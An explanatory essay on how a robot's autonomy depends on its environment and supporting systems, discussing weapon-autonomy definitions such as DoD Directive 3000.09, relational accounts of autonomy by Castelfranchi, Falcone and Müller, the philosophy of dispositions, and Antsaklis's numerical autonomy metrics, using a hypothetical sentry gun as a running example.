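# How a robot's autonomy depends on its environment and supporting systems, especially in war

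## What is meant by an autonomous machine

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task without a person directing each step. Robot vacuum cleaners, driverless trains and some missile-defence guns are examples. Each works only in certain surroundings and needs outside support, such as electricity, maps, radar data or repair crews. People therefore disagree about whether autonomy is a property of the machine alone or a relation between the machine, its task, its surroundings and its support. The answer matters a good deal in war, because opponents try to disrupt the surroundings and cut off the support, and a machine that fails may kill the wrong people.

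A gun on a fixed mount, with a camera and a computer, could be programmed to fire at any person the camera detects. South Korean companies have built sentry guns for a similar purpose. If soldiers install the gun over an empty border strip that nobody may enter, anyone who appears there is almost certainly an intruder, so the gun hits the targets its owners intend. If they move it to a wall above a busy street, it fires on shoppers. The machine and its software are the same, and it gets as much human instruction as before, yet few people would still say it can do its job on its own. Has the gun lost some of its autonomy, or only its chance of success?

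### Sense, decide, act

In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) write that every autonomous physical system combines the abilities to sense, decide and act.

Sensing requires a sensor, such as the gun's camera, and a program that interprets the data. Target-detection software commonly searches the raw data for patterns and compares them with examples stored in a computer's memory, either on the machine or elsewhere. The result goes to a control system, which determines what the machine does next. The simplest control systems are lists of if-then rules. A landmine has one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two set values. A robot vacuum cleaner may also have a model of its surroundings, such as a map of the floor. More elaborate control systems, which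 Boulanin and Verbruggen call deliberative, combine a model of how the world works with a numerical measure of how good each outcome would be, and search for the actions that score best. Their example is the Meteor air-to-air missile, whose control system computes the quickest and most energy-efficient path to a target fixed in advance. The machine then acts through motors, wheels, wings or, in this case, a gun barrel. The action changes the scene, the sensors detect the change, and the cycle starts again.

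"Decide" is a technical term here. Boulanin and Verbruggen point out that a control system does only what its programmers built it to do, however complex the program.

The surroundings supply the data for this loop and receive the action. They make the programmer's job harder when the sensors cannot observe everything relevant, when the place is unfamiliar, cluttered or changing quickly, when the same action can have different effects, and when somebody is trying to defeat the machine. The border strip presents few of these difficulties, although an intruder has reason to deceive the camera, while the street presents nearly all of them. A simple if-then rule works only where the sensors can observe everything that matters. "If there is a person, fire" is nearly adequate on the strip, because the fence and warning signs have already kept out almost everyone except intruders. The same rule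 fails in the street because it does not establish who the person is.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers often classify machines as automatic, automated or autonomous. An automatic machine, such as a robot arm on an assembly line, responds mechanically to its sensors, follows a fixed procedure and cannot cope with uncertainty in its surroundings. Automated and autonomous machines both handle some variation, and experts disagree about what separates them. Andrew Williams, a defence policy writer quoted by Boulanin and Verbruggen, calls a machine automated if it follows rules set in advance, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. He calls a machine autonomous if it understands a higher-level intention and chooses among several courses of action. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. Other experts think an autonomous machine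 is just a more complicated automated one.

In practice, people have found it difficult to measure how autonomous a given machine is. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a November 2026 draft by the philosophers Lundgren and Wood, treats autonomy as a sliding scale, without sharp lines. The sentry gun gives another reason to accept this view. On the empty strip, a gun with one if-then rule and a gun with a sophisticated planner would fire the same shots, so an observer could tell them apart only in a harder environment. Any machine also copes with variation only up to some limit, and how much variation it meets depends on where somebody puts it.

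A single machine can also be at several points on the scale at once. A drone may steer itself but leave the choice of target to a person. For this reason, Boulanin and Verbruggen prefer to speak of autonomy in particular functions, and Lundgren and Wood suggest stating, for each stage of an attack (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), whether the machine works alone. Machines that choose their own targets worry many more people than machines that only steer themselves.

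### The philosopher's word and the engineer's

"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant called a will autonomous when it obeys a moral law that it gives itself through reason, rather than taking its law from someone's orders or its own appetites. Later philosophers also use a looser idea, personal autonomy, which a person has when she runs her life by values that she accepts as her own on reflection. Both ideas concern where a person's aims come from.

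The engineer's sense of autonomy leaves that question out. People gave the sentry gun its purpose, rules and targets, but it still counts as autonomous because nobody directs it when it fires. The political theorist Heather Roff, whom Lundgren and Wood quote, calls machine autonomy fundamentally different from moral autonomy. Lundgren and Wood say that human beings make choices, while machines, so far, execute processes.

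People confuse the two senses because they share a word. Someone who hears "autonomous weapon" with Kant in mind may picture a machine that chose to kill and could bear the blame. The confusion also occurs in the opposite direction. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This committed Britain to little because the definition was so demanding. Lundgren and Wood think that the ministry shaped the definition to suit its political aim. The ministry has since adopted a less demanding one.

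A less obvious confusion, between Kant's sense of autonomy and the engineer's, bears directly on the gun in the street. In Kant's sense, a person does not become less autonomous by needing food, roads and doctors, and a prisoner who can accomplish almost nothing may still give himself the law. The engineer's sense is about getting a task done without help, so it would take a separate argument to show that a machine's autonomy does not depend on its surroundings and supplies.

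Some critics would rather drop the word "autonomy". Boulanin and Verbruggen cite two researchers, Stensson and Jansson, who hold that it implies qualities no technology can have. They also cite the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, which concluded in 2012 that people supervise every system to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous weapons, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors. The comparison is fair, but it only rules out full autonomy. A sailor under orders still acts without instruction for hours at a time, and this is the kind of partial independence engineers want to describe.

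### The American definition and its rivals

Weapons policy has mostly adopted the engineer's sense. The best-known definition comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 wording was "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported when the directive came out, but the meaning is the same because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) also read the new text as keeping the old definition.

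The department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than any tank of a certain model. It defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that selects targets itself but is designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

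Many writers describe the same differences by a person's place in the loop. Each engagement needs the approval of a human in the loop. A human on the loop can only watch the engagement and stop it, and a human out of the loop can do neither. These terms only roughly match the department's. For example, it still classes a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch as semi-autonomous if an operator picked the target.

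The phrase "human in the loop" has caused confusion in Washington too. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis that predates the directive's 2023 text, noted that the phrase never appeared in Department of Defense policy. In 2026 a department official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is hard to reconcile with a definition written for weapons that select and engage targets with no further input. The department instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to switch a weapon on.

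The definition may not last, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports, to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter against a rushed revision that would shorten testing or reduce human judgment. The deadline fell in early September. Lundgren and Wood still quoted the 2023 wording as the department's own in November, but that does not show whether a new version exists.

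There is no agreement outside the department either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, made a similar complaint in July. A United Nations expert group has since settled on a wording close to the American one, but not every state has accepted it.

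Lundgren and Wood sort the competing definitions into two families. On the "standard" view, shared by the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. Lundgren and Wood find this definition too broad because it includes landmines, military attack dogs, arguably soldiers, and perhaps even a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. Read strictly, it also excludes broken weapons, because they cannot select targets.

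"Demanding" definitions add conditions. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require, among other things, an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a machine able to rewrite itself could never pass the legal review required for new weapons, and that the definition therefore settles the debate about legality in advance. The objection seems stronger for machines that keep learning in the field than for everything that can "change its own internal states", which includes almost any computer.

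One proposed base definition of an autonomous weapon is a machine-based weapon system that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets once activated, without human input at the time. People using this definition then add terms to suit their purpose, such as the level of autonomy, the functions it covers, or whether the weapon targets people or equipment.

The American definition mentions neither the environment nor the supporting systems. The environment is everything outside the machine that affects whether its task succeeds, such as terrain, weather, bystanders and opponents. The supporting systems are the people, equipment and services that the machine draws on. The base definition and the list of optional terms also omit both, though Lundgren and Wood do not present the list as complete. Under either definition, the sentry gun is the same autonomous weapon whether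 it is on the border or in the street.

A few definitions refer to more than the machine itself. Taddeo and Blanchard place their artificial agent in a "dynamic operating environment". According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Holy See characterises armed robots partly by the surroundings in which they operate. NATO's glossary includes in a "weapon system" all the equipment, services and personnel that the system needs to be self-sufficient. CSIS wants to widen the American definition in a similar way, to cover the software that links sensors to weapons as well as the drone.

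The Department of Defense considers a weapon's surroundings when approving it, though not when classifying it as autonomous. Its policy calls for weapons that complete an engagement within the time, area and environmental limits that commanders intend, and that otherwise break off or ask an operator. A modified version of an approved weapon may need a new senior review if it is meant for a substantially different environment. The glossary lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, next to jamming and degraded communications. This makes the phrase "if it works properly" hard to apply, because a gun that shoots shoppers after someone hangs it over a street has plainly failed even though none of its parts is broken.

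### Three ways to depend

When people claim that a robot's autonomy depends on its environment or its support, they may mean any of three things.

People who call a machine autonomous may mean that it can reach certain goals unaided in certain circumstances. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner works well on a bare floor but jams on a fringed rug.

When people discuss whether a machine is autonomous, they may be referring to its resource dependence, meaning what it must get from outside to reach its goal. A car's satellite navigator works out the route without anyone's advice, but only while it receives satellite signals.

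Or they may mean independence from other agents, which is how far the machine pursues its goals without input from its makers, its users or anyone else. A washing machine can finish its cycle with nobody home, but someone has to hold an electric drill the whole time it is working.

The sentry gun shows that a machine's success in its surroundings, its need for supplies and its independence from human approval can change separately. Moving the gun from the border to the street makes it fail at its task, but it uses the same power and ammunition as before and still fires without anyone's approval. If a soldier above the street must approve each shot, the gun loses independence and probably shoots fewer of the wrong people. If someone cuts its power cable, it stops in either place, whether or not a soldier is watching.

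## Autonomy as a relation: from whom, for what and with which resources

India became independent of Britain in 1947 but kept importing British machinery. A country is always independent of some particular power and in some particular respect. Several researchers think the word "autonomous" works the same way. If they are right, "this robot is autonomous" is incomplete until someone adds who or what the robot is autonomous from, and for what purpose.

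### Autonomous from what?

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, called autonomy a relational concept. An agent, which in this literature means anything that acts to achieve goals, can be autonomous from the stimuli in its environment and from other agents.

An agent has autonomy from stimuli if outside events do not dictate what it does. A landmine has none, since the right weight sets it off every time. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a little, because when its sensors detect open floor, it drives on or turns away depending on whether the map marks that area as clean. As Castelfranchi (2011) explained in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, the behaviour of such an agent depends on its internal state, how it interprets the stimulus and the outcome it anticipates. It acts unless its goal is already satisfied.

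No machine is completely independent of outside causes. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that in a deterministic world every event influences every system to some degree. An agent also has to respond to its surroundings to adapt to them. They concluded that independence must involve selective attention, the ability to control where and when outside information and energy take effect. They conceded that this is not enough for autonomy, because an ordinary computer program also responds to the keyboard at some times and ignores it at others.

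Autonomy from other agents, or social autonomy, faces a different threat, because other agents may try to influence or exploit an agent. Castelfranchi described an architecture with a "double filter" against influence, which gives an agent control over its beliefs and its goals. Promises and threats cannot change what such an agent believes. Someone can bribe a guard to leave the gate, for example, but cannot bribe him to believe that nobody is coming. The agent may adopt somebody else's goal, but only because it serves a goal the agent already has.

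A sentry gun has no such control over its goals, because people set them. To describe such machines, Castelfranchi distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy works out how to achieve a goal that someone else has set, while an agent with motivational autonomy has its own goals. In a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012), he described the merely executive agent as one that follows orders, with some freedom over when and how to act. The Meteor missile fits this description, because people have already fixed its target.

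### Goals, resources and powers

A robot's autonomy is relative to a goal as well as to another party. For example, a drone may be autonomous from a person for steering but not for choosing targets. Castelfranchi added that an agent's autonomy from someone may also depend on the context. In his commentary for Duch and colleagues, he added abilities and resources to these factors.

*Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) combines several of these elements. For a given goal, and a given resource needed to reach it, an agent is either autonomous from its environment and other agents or dependent on them. A complete statement then has the form "X is autonomous from Y, for goal g, as regards resource r, in context c". For example, a delivery drone might be autonomous from its owner, for reaching an address, as regards steering, in light wind. On the same trip, it might depend on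 a satellite operator for position data.

Part of this theory now has a formal version. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, define a task τ as a pair made up of an action α and a goal g. They write

Pow(A, τ, c, t)

to mean that agent A has the power to achieve g through α, in context c and at time t. To have this power, A needs the physical and cognitive ability, and it also needs the resources, whether internal or external. They also give A a degree of ability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses its probability of succeeding at the task in that context. If A has the power, the number is above a high threshold σ. If A lacks the power, the number is below a lower threshold ζ. Between the two thresholds it is uncertain whether A has the power or not.

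Suppose that σ is 0.9 and ζ is 0.3, and that a delivery robot reaches the right door 95 per cent of the time on dry pavement, 60 per cent in rain and 10 per cent in snow. The same robot then has the power to deliver on dry pavement but lacks it in snow. Whether it has that power in rain is open, because 60 per cent falls between the two thresholds.

Falcone and Castelfranchi include the weather and even gravity in the context. When nobody specifies a context, they assume standard conditions, meaning the situation in which the agent usually operates. Perhaps people so often call a robot autonomous without saying where because they have its usual workplace in mind.

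Dependence on another agent then has a simple definition:

ObjDep(A, B, τ, c, t) = LoPow(A, τ, c, t) ∧ Pow(B, τ, c, t)

LoPow means the agent lacks the power, and ∧ means "and". So A depends on B for a task if A cannot do it and B can. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this dependence objective because it holds whether or not A or B knows about it. If a neighbour can carry the parcel through the snow, the delivery robot depends on the neighbour. If nobody can get through, the robot cannot deliver the parcel, but it depends on no one.

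The formula gives an odd result for borrowed resources. External resources count towards an agent's power, so a drone that is receiving satellite signals has the power to find its way. By the formula, it therefore does not depend on the satellite operator, and could begin to do so only once the signal disappeared. Falcone and Castelfranchi also say in words that A depends on B if the task requires actions, plans or resources that B owns and A does not own, or cannot get as conveniently. By that explanation, the drone depends on the satellite operator even while it is receiving the signal. The verbal explanation seems the better guide, because people usually want to know what a machine depends on before it stops working.

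If autonomy consists in having powers, other agents can add to it. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that acting within a group limits an agent's autonomy but may also increase it by providing powers and resources. For example, a drone in a formation has to keep its distance from the others but may receive radar data that its own sensors could not collect. In *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, Pianca and Santucci (2022) similarly argue that robots working among people can become truly autonomous only through interdependence, because they acquire shared practices and principles from continual exchanges with others.

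### An argument that autonomy is relative

These accounts suggest a short argument against treating autonomy as a property of the machine alone:

1. To call a machine autonomous is to say that it does something unaided.
2. What a machine can do unaided varies with its location and its supplies.
3. So nothing in the machine alone settles whether it is autonomous.

A machine's abilities vary with its location and supplies. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, assess a robot's success within a specified environment, and they note that a ground robot will fail if it starts out falling from an aeroplane. Similarly, a sentry gun on a border strip might do its job unaided while an identical gun above a street does not. Because the guns are identical, the difference in their autonomy must come from something outside them.

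The weak point is the word "unaided". The gun above the street also acts without help or instruction, but it does the wrong thing. Calling it less autonomous than the other gun assumes that autonomy means succeeding without help, not merely acting without help.

Researchers disagree about this assumption. In their survey of definitions, Goodrich and colleagues found one group that treats autonomy as a capability and another that treats it as a social relation between a robot and the people around it. In the first group, Huang and colleagues equate a robot's autonomy with its "own capability to achieve its mission goals". Kim, Anthis and Sebo write in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* that research on how people and robots interact rarely goes beyond a single scale of how far a robot operates without human intervention. The two sentry guns get the same score on that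 scale.

### The animal in the cave

The philosopher Vincent Müller also measures autonomy by the absence of input from others, and he gives a reason for leaving out the physical environment. Müller (2012), in *Autonomous Cognitive Systems in Real-World Environments*, starts from the difficulty that Covrigaru and Lindsay noticed. Defining an autonomous system as one that acts "by itself" is not much use, because outside causes always affect every system. He therefore defines autonomy as a relation in which X is autonomous from Y exactly when Y contributes no input to X's pursuit of its goals.

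Müller then makes two changes to the definition. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree, because input comes in degrees, and he requires both X and Y to be agents. He adds the second requirement because of cases like an animal that can live only in a particular cave. He would not say that its need for the cave reduces its autonomy. On his final definition, X's autonomy from Y is the degree to which X pursues its goals without input from Y, where Y may be a maker, a user or any other agent.

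If this is right, the argument for relativity fails as it stands. Moving the sentry gun from the border to the street changes how well it performs, but nobody starts giving it input, so its autonomy stays the same. Even so, autonomy in Müller's sense depends on what other agents do as well as on the machine. For example, Dumouchel (2021) writes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system can recognise and engage a hostile object on its own, but that the navy chooses to have a person authorise each launch. Aegis also has a "casualty" mode, in which it acts alone when the operator is incapacitated. Inspecting the equipment could therefore show which modes it has, but not how much say a person would have in its launches.

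Müller moves rather quickly from the cave to the rule that Y must be an agent. The cave is a single example, and he presents it as his own judgement about how to use the word "autonomy". Castelfranchi uses the word differently, since he treats the environment as one of the things an agent can be autonomous from. But he means autonomy from the environment's stimuli, and an agent can need something from its environment without being controlled by those stimuli. A landmine needs almost nothing from its surroundings and has no autonomy from stimuli, while a chess computer needs mains electricity that doesn't determine its moves. The cave animal may be like the chess computer, in which case Castelfranchi could agree that it has plenty of autonomy from stimuli. Müller's view conflicts instead with that of Castelfranchi and Falcone, who count a needed resource as something the animal depends on.

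Müller's examples from biology raise a further problem. He says that a plant living in symbiosis with another has less autonomy with respect to its partner. But suppose that one plant gets its nitrogen from a partner and another gets the same nitrogen from the soil. On his definition, the partnered plant is less autonomous, although both plants need the same thing. Similarly, a drone that navigates by satellite would be less autonomous than one that navigates by the stars, because people run the satellites.

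Müller could reply that autonomy concerns only certain types of input, since his definition lets people specify the type they mean. A position signal gives the drone information but does not tell it where to go. If only instructions count, the drone is as autonomous when it navigates by satellite as when it navigates by the stars. But this reply ignores a good reason for singling out agents, which is that an agent, unlike a cave, can threaten to withdraw what it supplies. The government that runs the satellites could stop the drone by switching off the signal, without sending it any instructions. Castelfranchi also argues that relations of dependence and power limit an agent's autonomy. It therefore seems better to record supplies from other agents separately than to count them as instructions or leave them out.

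Müller does consider the environment when he explains why autonomy is useful. A robot needs little autonomy in a factory, where programmers can anticipate nearly everything. His contrasting example is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when no robot could cope inside the damaged reactor because nobody could specify the conditions there in advance. So on his view, the surroundings determine how much autonomy a task requires but don't directly affect how much the robot has.

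### The key and the lock

Someone might accept that autonomy is an ability to succeed and still object to the argument for relativity. A pianist staying in a hotel without a piano can still play the piano. Philosophers call this a general ability and contrast it with the specific ability to play here and now, which the pianist lacks. Similarly, the gun above the street might keep its general ability to guard a place and lack only the conditions for using it.

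Philosophers have argued about the same question for dispositions, which are properties such as fragility that an object can have for years without ever showing them. Many hold that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning they depend only on what the object itself is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis held that if two things are exact intrinsic duplicates and obey the same laws of nature, "then they are disposed alike". The two sentry guns are exact duplicates, so if autonomy is a disposition and Lewis was right, they are equally autonomous.

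In 1980 Sydney Shoemaker described a case that seems to contradict this view. His key has the disposition to open his front door. If a locksmith replaces the lock with a different kind, the key loses that disposition, although the key itself has not changed. Defenders of the intrinsic view answer that the key's real disposition was to open locks of a certain type, which it still has.

Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that this answer fails because many dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object can gain or lose them through changes elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognisability among her examples. Weight is perhaps the clearest, since an astronaut weighs less on the Moon even if her body hasn't changed.

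In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) replied to McKitrick with his own definition, which he argued is simpler than hers and fits better with the accepted definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic properties. He also appealed to the intuition that an object would have a disposition even in a world that contained nothing else. This intuition is more helpful for some dispositions than for others. A glass alone in the universe does seem fragile, but it sounds strange to say that a key alone in the universe can open Shoemaker's front door, because there is no door.

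For robots, this dispute matters less than one might expect, because the two sides can agree about the facts. The statement "this gun would hit only intruders if only intruders could enter its field of fire" is true of both guns, wherever they are, and an engineer could check it by examining either one. But "this gun hits only intruders where it is now" is true of the gun on the border and false of the gun above the street. A defender of intrinsic abilities can say that the first statement describes the gun's real ability, and a relativist can point out that commanders also need to know whether the second is true.

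This defense of the intrinsic view includes the conditions in the description of the ability, as Shoemaker's opponents did with the type of lock. The ability is then to reach a certain goal in certain conditions, with certain supplies. So the objection shows that something about autonomy belongs to the machine, but it does not justify saying simply that a machine is autonomous. The argument for relativity is best read as showing that this statement is incomplete.

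When a delivery robot starts to succeed more often, either its makers have improved it or someone has cleared the pavement. Only the improvement to the robot will go with it to another town. Defenders of intrinsic abilities are right to distinguish these two causes, and relativists can easily overlook the difference. Talk of intrinsic abilities also allows some comparisons between robots regardless of where they are now. If one robot succeeds everywhere that another does, and in further places as well, it is the more capable of the two even when both are in storage. Many pairs cannot be ranked this way, such as a robot submarine and a robot vacuum cleaner, which have no working conditions in common.

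One can also include the support without giving up intrinsic dispositions. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) notes that two things can each be disposed to respond to the other's presence and jointly produce a single response. A key and its lock open a door together, and a drone and a satellite network together work out the drone's position. One could then say that the ability belongs to the pair, though it would still depend on the pair's surroundings, such as whether an enemy is jamming the signal.

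### Whose goals does the machine serve?

Some writers think that where goals come from matters more than how well or how independently a machine pursues them. They argue that this difference in origin gives "autonomy" different meanings for organisms and machines.

Dumouchel says that an organism's autonomy is related to its ability to survive and reproduce, and that nobody has defined it in advance. But a robot's makers determine what its autonomy consists in, and they call it autonomous to the extent that it does by itself what they want it to do. An autonomous weapon made to track missiles or find enemy radars should do that and nothing else. For such a machine, "any departure from its predetermined objectives constitutes a malfunction", and Dumouchel calls its condition a kind of enslavement. He adds that human soldiers are already fully autonomous lethal weapon systems.

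Barandiaran (2003), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, says that people in robotics mostly use "autonomous" for a machine that has a body, operates in the real world and has no external energy supply. He thinks autonomy in a deeper sense is self-maintenance. An organism continually rebuilds itself through its metabolism and regulates its exchanges with its surroundings, for example through a cell's membrane or by breathing, to get the matter and energy it needs. These processes set a standard by which things can go well or badly for the organism. A process works properly if it helps to maintain the organism, and no outside observer has to decide this.

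On this account, needing its surroundings does not make an organism less autonomous, since regulating its exchanges with them is part of its autonomy. The cave animal would pass the test if it found its own food in the cave. A young animal that survives only because its parents feed it has less autonomy, and Barandiaran explicitly excludes parental care from what an animal achieves for itself. Researchers on biological autonomy have gone further in including the environment. One aim in IAS-Research's *Outonomy project description* (2020) is to enlarge the concept of autonomy to cover relevant aspects of the environment on which it relies. The project also considers symbiosis and pregnancy, cases in which it is hard to say where one autonomous system ends and the next begins.

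Müller had already answered the claim that real autonomy requires setting one's own goals. He argued that every system sets its goals within limits that its design imposes, and that each choice of goal has causes. People who decide that they want different goals judge their present goals by higher ones, so he saw setting goals as a way of pursuing higher-order goals and as just a further degree of autonomy with respect to another system. A tradition that began with the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela holds that only living, self-producing systems truly have goals. Müller advised against building this "ideology" into a first definition, though he allowed that some degrees of autonomy may be open only to living things.

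Covrigaru and Lindsay support him on the origin of goals. They say that someone who decides between watching television at home and going to the cinema chooses autonomously, even if she already had both goals. In their view, an autonomous system must have several independent top-level goals and choose among them, but it need not have created any of them. A chess program fails this standard because its only top-level goal is to win at chess. The sentry gun fails it for the same reason, although it meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

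Organisms also start with goals they did not choose, such as a spider's goal of catching flies. Castelfranchi lists both evolution and design as sources of the goals an agent has from the start. So Dumouchel overstates the contrast when he writes that an organism's autonomy is "not in any way predefined".

His remark about malfunction is harder to answer. A soldier who refuses to fire may be disobedient or brave, but a sentry gun that stops firing at intruders is malfunctioning, because the people who built and bought it set the standard for its behaviour. Müller's argument shows that machines can choose their goals to a greater or lesser degree, but not that they set this standard themselves. If a gun could choose among ten goals and settled on an eleventh, its owners would still consider it faulty.

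Dumouchel's description fits weapons, which people buy for a definite purpose, better than it fits research robots that learn. Pianca and Santucci use "full autonomy" for the ability to choose one's own ultimate goals, and they wrote in 2022 that programmers still fixed those goals in every artificial agent. But a programmer may give a robot a goal as general as "be curious", and the robot then discovers and sets its own tasks. It is hard to say when such a robot would be departing from its predetermined objectives, unless it stopped exploring altogether.

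Looking after itself does not give a machine a standard of its own either. In another commentary for Duch and colleagues, the roboticist Antonio Chella mentions Ecobot, a robot designed to power itself by finding insects and turning them into energy. This makes Ecobot less dependent on people for power than a sentry gun on a cable. But its makers wanted a robot that feeds itself, and they would say it had failed if it let its power run down.

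### Disagreements that depend on the reading

Much of this debate is between people who use "autonomy" for different things. Müller and most researchers on human-robot interaction mean independence from other agents. Castelfranchi's social autonomy is close to this, while his autonomy from stimuli concerns how far the surroundings dictate what an agent does. Castelfranchi and Falcone focus mainly on dependence on resources, but also cover dependence on other agents. The "power" in their later formula amounts to success under given conditions and already includes the necessary resources. Goodrich and colleagues also measure success under given conditions.

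Dumouchel uses "autonomy" in more than one sense. He is referring to resources when he writes that drones are autonomous only as parts of larger systems, but when he contrasts robots with organisms, he is asking where their aims come from. That question is closer to Kant's than to the engineer's.

Once these readings of "autonomy" are separated, the cave example poses little difficulty. The animal takes no instructions, it needs the cave, and it would die elsewhere. Müller could agree with Castelfranchi and Falcone on all three statements and differ only about which of them the word "autonomy" should cover. Whether a group increases a drone's autonomy also depends on the reading. Radar data from other drones can help it succeed in more places and make it more dependent on them, without changing how many orders it takes.

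Whether the argument for relativity is sound also depends on what autonomy means. If autonomy means success under given conditions, the argument is sound, provided that its conclusion is about the machine's success in its present location. It is also sound if autonomy is a matter of resource dependence, because whether a machine can get what it needs depends on more than the machine. If autonomy means independence from other agents, the conclusion is still true, but the argument wrongly bases it on location and supplies instead of on whether other people intervene.

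There is still disagreement about supplies that come from other agents, such as satellite signals. These are not instructions, but someone can control the machine by withholding them. There is also disagreement about whether a machine can be autonomous in the way an organism is if its makers and owners decide what counts as a malfunction.

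## Engineering measures of autonomy: goals, uncertainty and operating conditions

An engineer choosing between two robots, or writing a contract for one, needs to state what the robot must do and in which conditions. She would probably also like to know which of the two is more autonomous. Since the 1970s, engineers have proposed definitions, scores and ranked levels of autonomy to help with this. Most measure success under given conditions, independence from other agents, or both.

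### Goals and uncertainties

In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), the control engineer Panos Antsaklis defines autonomy relative to a set of goals, G, and a set of uncertainties, U. The uncertainties are things that may vary in the machine or its surroundings and that affect whether it reaches those goals. A system is autonomous with respect to G under U if it can achieve every goal in G without external intervention, despite every uncertainty in U.

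Antsaklis compares the word "autonomous" with "optimal". Anything is optimal with respect to something, so someone who calls a design optimal has said very little until they name what it minimises, such as cost, and the constraints it has to meet.

The definition includes uncertainty because, in a perfectly known world, a machine's makers could script every movement in advance. A car's cruise control, for example, has the goal of holding a steady speed, and it needs sensors because the slope, wind, road surface and engine temperature vary.

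An airport train and a car in a city both carry people from one place to another. The train runs on rails that passengers are very unlikely to cross, so the main thing that varies is how people get on and off at each station. Even if the car never leaves its lane, it has to deal with traffic lights, pedestrians who step out unexpectedly, other drivers who change lanes without warning, and weather that affects its sensors and braking distance. Antsaklis concludes that the car is much harder to design, although the two goals are similar, because its set of uncertainties, U, is much larger.

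If the sentry gun's goal is to hit intruders and nobody else, it is autonomous under the uncertainties of the border strip but not under those of the street, wherever it is placed. How the gun achieves this goal doesn't matter, because Antsaklis deliberately leaves sensors, feedback and intelligence out of the definition of autonomy.

The word "every" makes the definition strict. If deer sometimes wander onto the strip, and the gun has once mistaken a deer for a person, it is not autonomous under any set U that includes deer. Antsaklis allows for this by letting the goal include a probability, such as keeping a system stable with 95 per cent probability. Somebody then has to choose an acceptable error rate, which is hardly a technical decision for a gun.

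### Turning the definition into a number

The definition already ranks a machine above another that reaches the same goals but copes with less. To compare machines that differ in both goals and uncertainties, Antsaklis multiplies two scores:

L = M_G × M_U

L is the level of autonomy. M_G measures the goals by their number, importance and complexity, and M_U measures the uncertainties by their number, size and frequency. He also gives a second formula:

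L = M_G / M_I

Here M_I measures the outside intervention the machine needs to reach its goals. A smart thermostat that notices when people leave the house has a higher level of autonomy than a simple one they must keep adjusting, because it provides the same comfort with less help. The second formula follows from the first if M_I × M_U = 1, which Antsaklis simply assumes.

Antsaklis's worked example uses the six levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society. They run from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere. Antsaklis gives every level the same goal, to drive as well as a person under any normal road conditions, and sets M_G at 10. He then chooses values for uncertainty and intervention, and later mentions an alternative set of values for intervention.

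| Driving level | M_U | M_I, first choice | L, first choice | M_I, second choice | L, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 40 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/10 | 100 | 1/10 | 100 |

With the first choice, both formulas give the same result, and a level 4 car is four-fifths as autonomous as a level 5 car. With the second choice it is one-twentieth as autonomous, although the cars are the same.

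The first choice also makes intervention drop from 10 to 1/2 between level 0 and level 1. That would mean 95 per cent less work for the driver, even though a level 1 car helps only with steering or only with speed. The second choice is more believable here, but it breaks the rule that M_I × M_U = 1. At level 1, for example, the product is 16. The sum of the two numbers is nearly constant, at about 10 for every level.

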